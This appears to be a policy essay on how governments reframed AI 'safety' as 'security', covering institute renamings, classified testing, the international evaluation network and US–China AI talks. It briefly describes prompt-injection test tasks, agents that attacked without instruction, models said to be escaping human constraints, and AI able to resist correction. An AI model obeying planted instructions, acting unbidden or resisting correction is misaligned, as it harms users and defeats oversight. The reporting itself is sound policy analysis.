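At the launch of the AI Action Plan in July 2025, Trump said he couldn't stand the word "artificial". On 22 September 2026 he told the UN General Assembly that American documents would from then on use "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) traces the campaign and quotes the executive order that followed on 29 September, the day of the accord. Under the order, agencies must use the new term as far as the law permits and "will not acknowledge" the old one.

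The order defines super intelligence (SI) as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). This includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals set by people, such as a spam filter.

The executive branch's use of "superintelligence" to mean AI in general is confusing because AI researchers already use the word for systems far beyond human abilities. The fear of losing control of such a system is a large part of what "AI safety" used to mean, and an official who wants to warn about it now needs another term. When Senator Bernie Sanders called in December for a ban on superintelligence, he meant something that does not yet exist, but by the executive branch's definition he was asking to ban all AI. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman,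 said that Congress would keep the term for models at or near the "high bar" of superintelligence.

Most agencies complied, though not consistently. The State Department's page on its supply-chain initiative first calls it an effort on Super Intelligence but then uses "AI" four times. California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to keep the old term.

CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) as part of this campaign. The exact date is unclear, but the change most likely came in the two weeks after Trump's order, since NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), the agency's general page on AI, had its new title by 30 September and Reuters was using the centre's new name on 12 October. CAISSI describes its role as helping with "harnessing and securing the potential of commercial SI systems". Little about the centre's purpose can be inferred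 from the 2026 renaming, because every other agency had to make the same substitution, whereas the 2025 renaming had at least removed a word that some officials disliked.

### Closer to the White House

CAISI's position in government changed more than its tasks. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that Fall resigned in July after three months and that the director of NIST, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. On 12 October, Reuters reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross.

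The Associated Press reported in November that, according to two former officials, the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that working closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, because the centre would also have more to lose by contradicting the president if it worked more closely with him.

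The centre's May finding that DeepSeek's prices were lower did not suit the administration. Staff who answer to the White House would probably find such a result harder to publish.

The White House did not answer the agency's questions about CAISSI but said that Trump had asked his council of science advisers for a report on risks. Giella reports that the administration has also set up a Super Intelligence Task Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

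### Did "safety" return?

Several headlines in 2026 announced that the US government had turned toward AI safety. Axios described a White House "pivot toward safety" as early as May, because officials who had wanted rapid development without guardrails were now considering checks on new models. This was a real change of policy, but "safety" was the reporters' word, and neither NIST's announcement nor Executive Order 14409 uses it. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet on the order, still credited Trump with eliminating Biden's "overreaching and harmful AI policies".

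The language of safety returned in September. The accord refers to companies developing their technology "safely" and to "a safe future for everyone", and Trump promised to have AI "nice and safe". Defending his new term in December, he joked that AI "might be too super" at times and warned that "we have to be a little bit careful with that". The tone is noticeably different from Vance's in Paris nineteen months before the accord, when he mocked "hand-wringing about safety".

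In these statements, though, safety is something companies owe the public. The government's own duties are still described as security, from the NSA's benchmark to the name in Obernolte's bill. The clearest exception is the guidance on incidents during training and evaluation, since the summer's incidents had shown that an agent can cause one without an attacker.

### Secret results and outside checks

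One argument for keeping test results secret is that they could help attackers. If a report shows that one model is far better than the others at breaking into networks, criminals learn which model to steal or jailbreak. If it also describes how testers got around the safeguards, they learn how to do it. The NSA has a further reason for secrecy, because a detailed benchmark could reveal which weaknesses American intelligence knows about. OpenAI argues in *A blueprint for a federal framework* that the government can contribute things no company can replicate, such as classified intelligence and secure computing. The government could hardly use these in tests that it had to publish in full.

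Secrecy also makes tests more accurate, because models may learn the answers in training once questions circulate widely. Max Fenkell of Scale AI gave this as the reason for withholding the DualChem data from developers.

These are better reasons to hide test questions and methods of attack than to hide the results. An attacker learns little from a success rate that the developer's own advertising doesn't reveal, and the UK institute published such figures for OpenAI's newest models on 1 December. CAISI reported in July that an open-weight Chinese model had never refused to help write code that exploits software flaws. That finding is at least as useful to a criminal as a score for an American model that its developer can monitor and withdraw. The American results were arguably more sensitive because the models were more capable, but halting publication for American models and not Chinese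 ones also suits the American companies and a government that wants to sell their products abroad.

The main drawback of secrecy is that outsiders cannot check the work. Independent researchers have often found flaws in published AI tests, and testers have improved the tests as a result. Only people with clearance can scrutinize a classified benchmark, and most of them work for the same government. OpenAI's blueprint calls for decisions about frontier AI to go through democratic processes "informed by a robust understanding of frontier capabilities", but voters and most members of Congress cannot get that understanding from results they are not allowed to see.

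A published summary of the test results, even a delayed one, would have helped outsiders judge the export-control action. Officials may have found something alarming in Anthropic's models in June, but they may also have been continuing their quarrel with a company they had already labelled a supply chain risk. Budd had asked for publication only "to the extent possible", which leaves room for delays and omissions.

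In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information even about its voluntary testing framework. The framework sets out how companies and agencies deal with each other, so the concern that disclosure could help attackers hardly applies.

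## International scientific cooperation on AI risk

Britain and the US also led an international network of AI safety institutes, which dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025. By then neither country had a safety institute, although several other members did. The network has never included China, but the American and Chinese presidents discussed AI at three meetings in 2026. Chinese officials spoke more openly about losing control of AI than American officials did.

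### From Seoul to San Francisco

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ten countries and the EU said they aimed to build a network to speed up AI safety science. In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the signatories suggested exchanging evaluations, sharing information about models' capabilities and risks, and monitoring safety incidents. They also wanted to promote "appropriate research security practices". They set no specific goals or mechanisms, as CSIS noted in *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024).

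The founding members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Germany and Italy had signed in Seoul but were not founding members. China had attended the Bletchley summit, but Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* called it "notable by its absence" from the network. All the members still used the term "safety" at the time, so the later shift to "security" cannot explain China's absence.

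The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the US institute as its chair. The members agreed that assessments of AI risk should be transparent and reproducible. Governments and philanthropies also promised more than $11 million for research on the dangers of AI-generated content, such as child sexual abuse material and impersonation. According to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, the US also hoped to avoid a "patchwork of global governance that could hamper innovation". American officials therefore already had a commercial reason for cooperating seven months before Howard Lutnick's blunter instruction to resist burdensome foreign rules.

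### Three joint tests

The members ran three joint tests between November 2024 and July 2025, mainly to learn how to test models together. American, British and Singaporean experts led the first. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and whether it made things up when answering questions about a given text. They found that small differences in method could change the results considerably, so two institutes might disagree about a model only because they had set up their tests differently.

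In the second exercise, testers examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, lists every member except the US as a participant. The American institute had just lost its director and the White House was reviewing the institute's work, which may explain the absence. The US was also missing from the third exercise, although it attended a meeting of the network in July 2025, according to the department.

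The third exercise was the largest and dealt with AI agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which used about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. As Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, the tasks came in three kinds:

- The user asks for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport.
- The user asks for something harmless, but a file the agent reads contains a planted instruction to send private data or money to a stranger.
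- The user asks for something harmless that could easily go wrong, such as posting a list of tweets, one of which contains a password.

The three kinds of task correspond to misuse, prompt injection and error, which are three of the four reasons an agent might copy a folder of confidential files to an outside server. The fourth is that the agent has an unintended aim of its own, which none of the tasks was designed to detect.

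The agents did poorly. In its best language, the larger of the two models passed about 57% of the tasks, and the smaller one about 35%. In an earlier exercise with ordinary conversations, the highest pass rates were around 99%. The new figures probably exaggerate the danger, because agents also failed if they refused a harmless task or, in the third kind of task, could not use their tools. Overall, safeguards were slightly stronger in English than in other languages, but not for every model or risk.

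The testers also checked whether AI models could replace human graders. The two models they tried disagreed with the human graders in about 23% and 28% of cases. In most languages, the models were more lenient than the humans because they missed nuances and inconsistencies. This matters for any institute that grades thousands of agent runs automatically.

The British led the part on hacking, in which three institutes tested two open models on public challenges. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that doubling the text an agent could process per attempt, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (roughly, pieces of words), produced almost no extra successes. Making the models' output more random worsened one model's results and hardly affected the other's. The agents ran into faults in the test computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so the scores may have understated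 their ability.

### A name about measurement

On 9 December 2025 the UK government confirmed that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The ten members stayed the same, and Britain became the network's coordinator. The change followed a meeting that the US centre hosted in San Diego the week before.

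The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the network's new name to its "evolving priorities" and the pace of AI development. It also stresses that people will adopt AI only if they trust it, as Peter Kyle did when he renamed the British institute. It does not explain what was wrong with the word "safety". The old name no longer fit the members, since the British and American institutes were no longer called safety institutes and the EU's AI Office never had been, but a network of "AI institutes" would have solved that problem too. The members instead chose a name that describes a method, much as Lutnick had chosen "standards", and it is easier to agree on a method than on a list of dangers.

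The US gave a more political account of the network's purpose. In *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (February 2026), NIST said the US took part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". NIST also credited the Center for AI Standards and Innovation with founding the network, though the center was still called the AI Safety Institute when the network was founded in November 2024.

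UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points the members agreed on that month, including that evaluators should set clear objectives, describe their methods so that others can repeat the test, and consider different languages and cultures. None of the eight mentions authoritarian influence. The members left five questions open, including how much evaluators should reveal about tests of dangerous capabilities.

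They met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first best-practice document, for companies and other outside evaluators. Canada's institute published an answer to the question about disclosure. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the institute argued for as much transparency as possible, but wanted evaluators to withhold jailbreak techniques and sensitive test data on hacking and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards.

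*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers tests that a computer can grade, mainly tests of capability. It excludes attacks on safeguards, most aspects of testing agents, and the "propensity evaluations" that misalignment research depends on, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way.

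The members reasonably began with the simplest tests and may cover the others later. They have said that they will turn to agents next. They also warned evaluators that automation can favour what is easy for a machine to score over what the evaluators want to know. A network of ten governments faces a similar temptation to favour what is easy to agree on. In this case, though, the narrow guidance did not stop the British institute from continuing its own research on sabotage.

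### Institutes that kept the word

Most of the other national institutes kept "safety" in their names after Britain and the US dropped it. Singapore and Canada still had AI Safety Institutes in July 2026, when their staff wrote for the network. Japan and South Korea had founded theirs under that name in 2024. Japan's institute uses the English word "safety", spelled phonetically, even in its Japanese name.

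India and Australia used "safety" in the names of new AI institutes while other governments were dropping the word. India, which is not a member of the international network of AI safety institutes, announced its IndiaAI Safety Institute in January 2025, two weeks before Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Australia announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2025, nine months after the British change.

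France has a National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security, known as INESIA. The British institute uses that English translation, but the French word *sécurité* can also mean safety, so the name is weak evidence of whether the French government has favoured safety or security.

An institute's name is at best a rough guide to its work. The British institute publishes a good deal on misalignment even though its name doesn't include "safety", and an institute that keeps the word can work mostly on fraud or unreliable chatbots. The names do show that there was no worldwide agreement to replace "safety" with "security".

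### The India summit, the safety report and a UN panel

The summits had dropped "safety" from their names before India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. The network's members planned to use the summit to compare their experience and agree on priorities. NIST said the American centre would "advocate for U.S. interests" and for high scientific standards in the network's discussions, including those in India.

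The International AI Safety Report has kept "safety" in its name. Thirty countries, including the US and China, contributed to the interim version of May 2024, as did the EU and the UN. Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues published a second full edition in 2026, and it still covers loss of control.

The UN's advisory body on AI proposed a scientific panel to report annually on AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks, and the General Assembly set one up in August 2025. The panel answers to nearly every government, including China's and those of many poorer countries that are not in the international network of AI safety institutes.

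*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) lists reviews of published evidence among the easier kinds of cooperation between rivals. Experts can agree on what the evidence shows without revealing anything new, though governments may press them to favour national interests. Reviewers can use only what others publish, so if the most important American tests stay classified, they will have to rely more on what companies and Britain's AI Security Institute choose to release.

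### Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese leaders were discussing AI before governments began replacing the term "AI safety" with "AI security" in 2025. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping put AI on the agenda of their 2023 summit, and their governments held a dialogue on it in Geneva in May 2024. That November, the two leaders agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

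Donald Trump and Xi returned to the subject in Beijing in May 2026. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed that they had agreed to a dialogue on AI between the two governments (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the aim was a protocol on best practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models" (Brookings, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, 2026). This is a typical security argument, and it gives the two rivals a common enemy. According to The Wire China, American media also reported, without official confirmation, that unexpected behaviour by AI systems was on the agenda.

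The Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, called AI a "new frontier" for cooperation with the US, as Tian reported in *World does not want 'AI Iron Curtain', China's Communist Party mouthpiece says*.

When Xi visited Washington in September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. The White House added that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Two months later, the Chinese state news agency's English reports still used "artificial intelligence".

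Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should guard against the "security risks" of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control", as quoted in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). If Xi used the word *anquan*, which can mean either safety or security, then "security" was the translator's choice. Either way, he linked it to human control. Trump said the next day that they would create "joint guardrails", but on the day of the meeting he had rejected global regulation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

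Bessent announced a more specific result, saying the presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The first phrase covers all military decisions and the second only major actions, so a drone that chose its own target in a minor skirmish would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, also quotes him as saying that American companies had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

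The strongest Chinese statement came a few days before the Shenzhen meeting, in an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal. According to the essay, frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and in an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, systems could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. None of the American government's main documents on testing had described misalignment and loss of control so plainly since those of the Biden administration.

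The blog post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, considers the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in so authoritative an outlet. But some readers may take the essay as the journal's view rather than a change of policy, and it does not call for slowing AI development. Chinese companies are not slowing down. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", which would bring it closer to the process the essay warns about.

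### What rivals can study together

Bucknall and colleagues identify four ways joint safety research could harm a country. It could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose secrets, or let a rival do damage directly, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. The table shows how these concerns apply to four areas of research.

| Area | Example | Main concern | Judgement |
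|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors may learn about a data centre's security; a rival may build in a way to cheat | Easier |
| Protocols | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | Governments may push standards that favour their own companies | Easier |
| Infrastructure | Sharing computing power or research software | A rival may use it to build more capable AI | Harder |
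| Evaluations | Testing models for help with weapons | Tests may contain sensitive national security information | Harder |

Verification is easier because one side only confirms a claim that the other has already made. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let others fly over their territory, but only with certified sensors whose resolution they had agreed on in advance. Inspectors could likewise confirm how much computing power an AI company had used without seeing the model it trained. To stop either side from building in a way to cheat, Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying people who find flaws. The methods are still immature, and a treaty limiting superintelligence, of the kind Katzke and Futerman want, would need much better ones.

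Protocols are easier because they mostly record what both sides already know. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on could start with a common definition of an incident and a list of what each side must report. It would matter a great deal whether the definition covers only attacks by people or also includes an agent that attacks someone without being told to, as several did in the summer of 2026.

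Methods for preventing misalignment are hard to classify in the table. Bucknall and colleagues think a state could share a technique that reliably stops AI from replicating or improving itself without human approval, provided it reveals no secrets. But some safety techniques also make models more capable, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. A government that shared such a technique with a rival might lose part of its lead.

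University researchers already share a good deal across borders without a treaty. Since 2017, China has been the most common foreign partner on American papers about AI safety, although most of those papers have no foreign co-author. The network's best-practice document is also public, so a laboratory in Shanghai can read it as easily as one in Toronto.

### Security as an obstacle and an opening

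Secrecy is the clearest obstacle so far. In February 2026, the US and the network's other members agreed that evaluators should describe their methods and choices so that others can repeat a test. In June, American officials told their centre to stop publishing its findings on models, and Trump ordered a classified benchmark, which outsiders cannot repeat. The US may still share the results privately with allies, as the British institute does with some of its work, but if intelligence ties decide who gets them, Kenya's scientists will benefit less than Britain's.

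Export controls have hindered talks less than one might expect. The Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and also restricted Chinese companies' rental of such chips in foreign data centres. The presidents still reached their agreement on military AI. The controls could do more harm to scientific cooperation, because joint experiments on frontier models need the computing power that the US is trying to keep from China.

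Bucknall and colleagues also predict that governments will be reluctant to jointly study how AI could attack power grids or water supplies, because each would have to describe its own weak points. Officials may also fear that joint tests would reveal how capable their best models are. These fears are plausible, but the two governments have published no joint tests that could confirm them.

Treating AI as a security issue has also helped cooperation. Britain and the US have shared intelligence for decades, and in July 2026 their institutes published a joint assessment of a Chinese model's hacking ability a week after the model was released. The network, by contrast, took more than a year and a half to complete its first best-practice document. The talks between Trump and Xi advanced furthest on military questions, where both governments had an interest in avoiding accidents.

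The Cold War provides a precedent for sharing safety methods with an enemy. In the early 1960s, the US gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Both sides gained from preventing an accidental explosion, and the designs were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Countries have also agreed on international standards for cryptography while keeping their own systems secret, which Bucknall and colleagues see as a possible template for protecting model weights.

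Biological weapons are a less encouraging precedent. The 1972 convention that bans them has no inspection system. Negotiators spent years drafting one, but the US rejected it in 2001, partly because officials feared that inspectors would expose biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. AI laboratories also hold both security and trade secrets, and a finished model is easier to copy than a laboratory's stock of pathogens.

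## Does securitization theory explain the shift?

In international relations theory, securitization is the process by which people come to treat an issue as a threat that justifies exceptional measures. Someone must claim that survival is at stake, an audience must accept the claim, and officials must then set ordinary rules aside. A government therefore has to do more than replace the word "safety" with "security" to securitize AI. The renamings of 2025 do not meet most of these conditions, though the American measures of June 2026 come closer to meeting them.

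### From a speech to an exceptional measure

Scholars at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute developed securitization theory in the 1990s. Its best-known statement is Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde's *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In the theory, a "securitizing actor", usually a political leader, declares that something threatens the survival of a "referent object", such as the nation. If the audience believes this, whether or not the danger is real, the actor can do things that would normally be unacceptable, such as governing in secret or bypassing parliament. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) stresses the theory's critical purpose of showing how emergency measures come to seem legitimate.

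Three years earlier, Wæver's *Securitization and Desecuritization* had compared calling something a security problem to making a promise or a bet. All three are speech acts, in which a person does something by saying it. A state that says "security" claims "a special right" to use whatever means it needs. For Wæver, a security problem must threaten a state's ability to govern itself, because a state that loses this ability can no longer settle any other question.

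Wæver's main example was Eastern Europe in the Cold War, where communist governments regarded almost all contact between their citizens and the West as a danger. West German politicians responded by making those governments feel safer, so they would have fewer excuses for repression. Wæver calls such a return to ordinary politics desecuritization, and sums up the aim as "less security, more politics". He also points out that the speech act can fail, as it did in 1989, when the regimes' appeals to order stopped working even on their own elites.

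Wæver wrote that something is a security problem "when the elites declare it to be so", which gives the audience little role. Stritzel (2007) finds several internal tensions in the Copenhagen scholars' attempts to build a fuller theory around the speech, the actor and the audience. Thierry Balzacq gives more weight to the audience and the circumstances. *‘Securitization’ revisited*, which he wrote with Sarah Léonard and Jan Ruzicka, describes commitments as arising from collective acceptance of a threat. On this view, a minister who warns of disaster does not securitize the issue if the public is indifferent.

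### Threat, risk or ordinary politics

Scholars are often criticized for seeing securitization everywhere. Corry (2012), in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, distinguishes it from managing risks, a different activity with its own advantages and dangers. Governments try to defend against threats, which cause harm directly, but they try to manage risks, the conditions that make harm possible, through long-term precautions. The paper was a reply to the argument that governments now take exceptional measures even against dangers that are merely possible.

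Climate politics shows why it matters to distinguish securitizing language from emergency measures. According to *Politics for the day after tomorrow*, people often describe climate change in apocalyptic terms, but the result is usually piecemeal, technical policy. Counting speeches alone would therefore suggest that climate change has been securitized, even though very few emergency measures have followed.

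The table simplifies the three-part version of the distinction in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025). The last row adds examples of how a government might respond to an AI model that is good at hacking.

| | Threat | Risk | Ordinary politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials say | This endangers our survival | These conditions could lead to harm | We can adjust this like any other policy |
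| What they try to do | Defend against the danger | Improve governance and resilience | Balance it against other goods |
| What this justifies | Secrecy and unconstrained action | Precautions and safety margins | Compromise |
| Example | Seizing the developer's servers | Testing the model before release | Weighing the cost of tests against the sales they delay |

### What studies of AI have found

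The theory applies fairly clearly to China. Zeng (2021), in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, examined official statements and concluded that the central government presented AI as a security matter to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. Old anxieties about technology and the regime's concern for its own survival encouraged this. Zeng warned that the resulting techno-nationalism could seriously harm the Chinese AI industry. Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, adds that the success of OpenAI's chatbot made Chinese leaders worry about ideology as well as competition, and that they responded by regulating generative AI.

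The American evidence is more mixed. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells analysed 25 texts by government bodies, technical experts and the media, using 30 codes for themes such as "adversary" and "regulation". They found both the threat logic and the risk logic within the government. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, militarization made up 10.67% of the coded passages and regulation 3.34%. In Biden's 2023 executive order the figures were 1.60% and 20.32%. The commission also mentioned China 696 times.

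Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's corpus ends in 2024, so it cannot show what changed with the renamings. In it, the boldest claims about survival came from people who spoke of "safety", so by the theory's own standard that was sometimes a more alarming word than "security". In 2023 the Center for AI Safety called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify this as macrosecuritization, in which the thing under threat is humanity rather than one state. A year and a half later, by contrast, the British government included fraud in its list of the most serious risks.

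Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared policy texts from the EU, the US and China for 2023 to 2025. They moved a window of 15 words through the texts and measured how often pairs of words fell within it together. For words x and y, their measure is

NPMI = ln[p(x,y) / (p(x)·p(y))] / −ln p(x,y),

where p is the share of windows that contain the word or the pair. Zero means that the words meet as often as chance would predict, and one that they always appear together. "Safety" was closest to "health" in the EU texts (0.517) and to "robustness" in the American ones (0.383), while *anquan* was closest to "stability" in the Chinese ones (0.242). Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same vocabulary to govern different things: a product, an engineering system and a part of the social order.

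The American result is weak because "robustness" probably occurs once in the American texts, next to "safety". It appears in only 15 windows, the number that a single occurrence would fall into if the window moves one word at a time. The European result is much firmer, since "health" appears in 975 windows. Guo and Zhang also pool three years of documents, so their results cannot show whether American usage changed after Trump returned to office.

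The two studies disagree about how much AI policy counts as securitization. Guo and Zhang assume that all three governments have securitized AI and ask what happened next. The American texts they study include Biden's order, but Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue that the order's reporting requirement needed no securitization, because drug and aviation companies follow similar rules. They would reserve the term for something like compulsory registration and control of every AI system above a certain capability. This stricter definition is better for studying the renamings, because if the term covers both a reporting requirement and a state of emergency, we cannot use it to identify which one a government chose.

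*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) predicts, based on theory rather than a test, that people will resist alarming claims about the AI they use every day but accept them more readily about systems they have never encountered. American officials did not quite fit this prediction in 2026. They acted after a model had demonstrated skill at hacking, so in this case concrete evidence made the alarm more persuasive. More generally, *Securitization Theory at a Crossroads*, a review of about 25 years of scholarship, finds that theoretical work has outpaced efforts to strengthen the empirical side.

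### Three moments put to the test

| | Did officials claim that survival was at stake? | Who accepted the claim? | Did they set ordinary rules aside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyle in Munich, February 2025 | Nearly, in one passage on losing control of AI | Hard to tell, since he needed nobody's consent | No |
| Lutnick's statement, June 2025 | No | He made no such claim | No |
| US measures, June 2026 | Not openly | Companies complied; a senator objected to the secrecy | Partly |

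Peter Kyle came close to securitizing AI when he said that losing control of AGI "must be avoided at all costs". Taken literally, that could justify almost any measure, but Kyle asked for no new powers and the government was delaying its AI bill. In a written statement to Parliament ten days later, he began with prosperity and wealth creation, and said that none of it was possible without mitigating AI's risks. He was describing the risks as an obstacle to growth, in the language of risk and trade-offs.

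Opponents of a policy can also use security claims. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025), for example, described weaknesses in AI models themselves as a threat to national security.

Howard Lutnick's statement went in the opposite direction. His complaint about regulation "under the guise of national security" resembles Wæver's own warning that elites can invoke security to serve themselves. But his position does not fit Wæver's idea of desecuritization well, because Wæver wanted more open political argument, while Lutnick wanted fewer limits on companies and kept the security tests.

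In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered a classified hacking benchmark, halted its testing centre's reports and forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. Securitization theory predicts this kind of secrecy and coercion. But Trump's order kept the testing framework voluntary, the export controls rested on existing law, and the models were available again after 19 days. These measures were unusual, but they fell well short of suspending normal politics.

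It also came without a major speech. The order is about protecting infrastructure from hackers, and officials published no test results to justify removing Anthropic's models. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells accept that securitization can happen through practice, when officials treat an issue as a threat. The events of June 2026 meet that standard at least in part, but they are a doubtful case by the 1998 standard, because the public heard little that it could accept or reject.

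Classification makes the audience especially hard to identify. Officials may have made a dramatic case to companies and colleagues with clearance, and may have convinced them. Outside that group, Senator Ted Budd objected to the secrecy, and the House Science Committee voted to establish the testing centre in law, which would return some of the work to ordinary politics.

### Why misalignment fits badly

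The theory is more useful for explaining why officials who adopt the language of security tend to look for an enemy. Wæver discussed the same problem with treating the environment as a security issue. In his account, security traditionally involves one side trying to impose its will on another. Pollution is usually unintentional, so the language of security fits it poorly, however much damage it does. He also reported other scholars' warnings that this language favours centralised state responses and "us versus them" thinking, and draws attention away from a country's own part in the problem.

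This describes American policy rather well. Lutnick told his centre to look for covert behaviour in adversaries' AI systems, and Trump's order of June 2026 treated AI agents as tools of criminals. A misaligned American model, by contrast, is a danger that Americans have created by accident.

A misaligned AI system is easier to describe as an opponent than polluted air is, because the AI can resist correction. Britain's AI Security Institute did much of its misalignment work after it changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name, so governments can overcome the tendency to look for a human enemy.

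A national security framing does not always work against wider cooperation. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of a government that forces companies to protect model weights from China. The government may care only about China, but the protection also makes it harder for terrorists to get the model.

### Party politics, industry and survival

Three other explanations compete with securitization. Each makes a prediction that the others do not.

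| Explanation | Distinctive prediction | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securitization | Officials claim a mortal danger, then take exceptional powers | Secrecy and forced withdrawal in June 2026 | No new powers in 2025; little public argument in 2026 |
| Party politics | A new government drops its opponents' words and favourite subjects, even if the danger is the same | Trump's repeal of Biden's order; the removal of "AI fairness" | In 2026 Trump's officials intervened more forcefully than Biden's had |
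| Industrial policy | Officials protect domestic companies' sales, even at some cost to security | Lutnick's opposition to foreign rules; Kyle's emphasis on growth | Anthropic had to withdraw its best products |
| Institutional survival | A threatened institute changes its language and keeps its work | Security testing continued in both countries | Ministers announced the names, and no public evidence shows that staff proposed them |

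Party politics is the best explanation of the American renaming. The party that took power in January 2025 had campaigned against Biden's AI policy, and the dangers of AI did not shrink between then and June. Party politics explains the British renaming less directly, because Labour had replaced the Conservatives in July 2024 and Kyle was still boasting of British leadership on AI safety in January 2025. If partisanship influenced the British decision, it was mostly American partisanship.

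Industrial policy explains why Lutnick chose "innovation" for the new name. Its supporters can also argue for it in the language of security. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how major AI companies presented their interests as matters of national security when the White House asked for advice on its AI Action Plan. Amazon, for example, wrote that economic and national security interests were best served by "technological dynamism and open markets". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that such language turns a debatable choice about regulation into a question of national survival.

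That would be an unusual form of securitization, in which the exceptional measure is to leave companies alone. But it cannot explain the first American step, because Trump repealed Biden's reporting duty in January 2025, before the companies sent their advice.

Institutional survival is the hardest explanation to test, because an institute that changes its language to protect itself has good reason not to say so. If the explanation were right, the institute in the most danger should have changed its vocabulary the most. The American institute was in much more danger than the British one, and it did drop "safety", but the name planned for it days earlier still contained the word. The British institute changed its name first, even though it had been promised long-term funding. A better argument for this explanation is that the British institute needed access to American models.

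The case for securitization is stronger for June 2026. A government concerned only with its companies' sales would not have taken Anthropic's best models off the market. A political grudge against Anthropic could explain that decision, but not why the government also asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6. Fear of what the new models could do explains both decisions. Internal records from that month could show whether officials believed the danger was exceptional, but much of the relevant evidence is classified.
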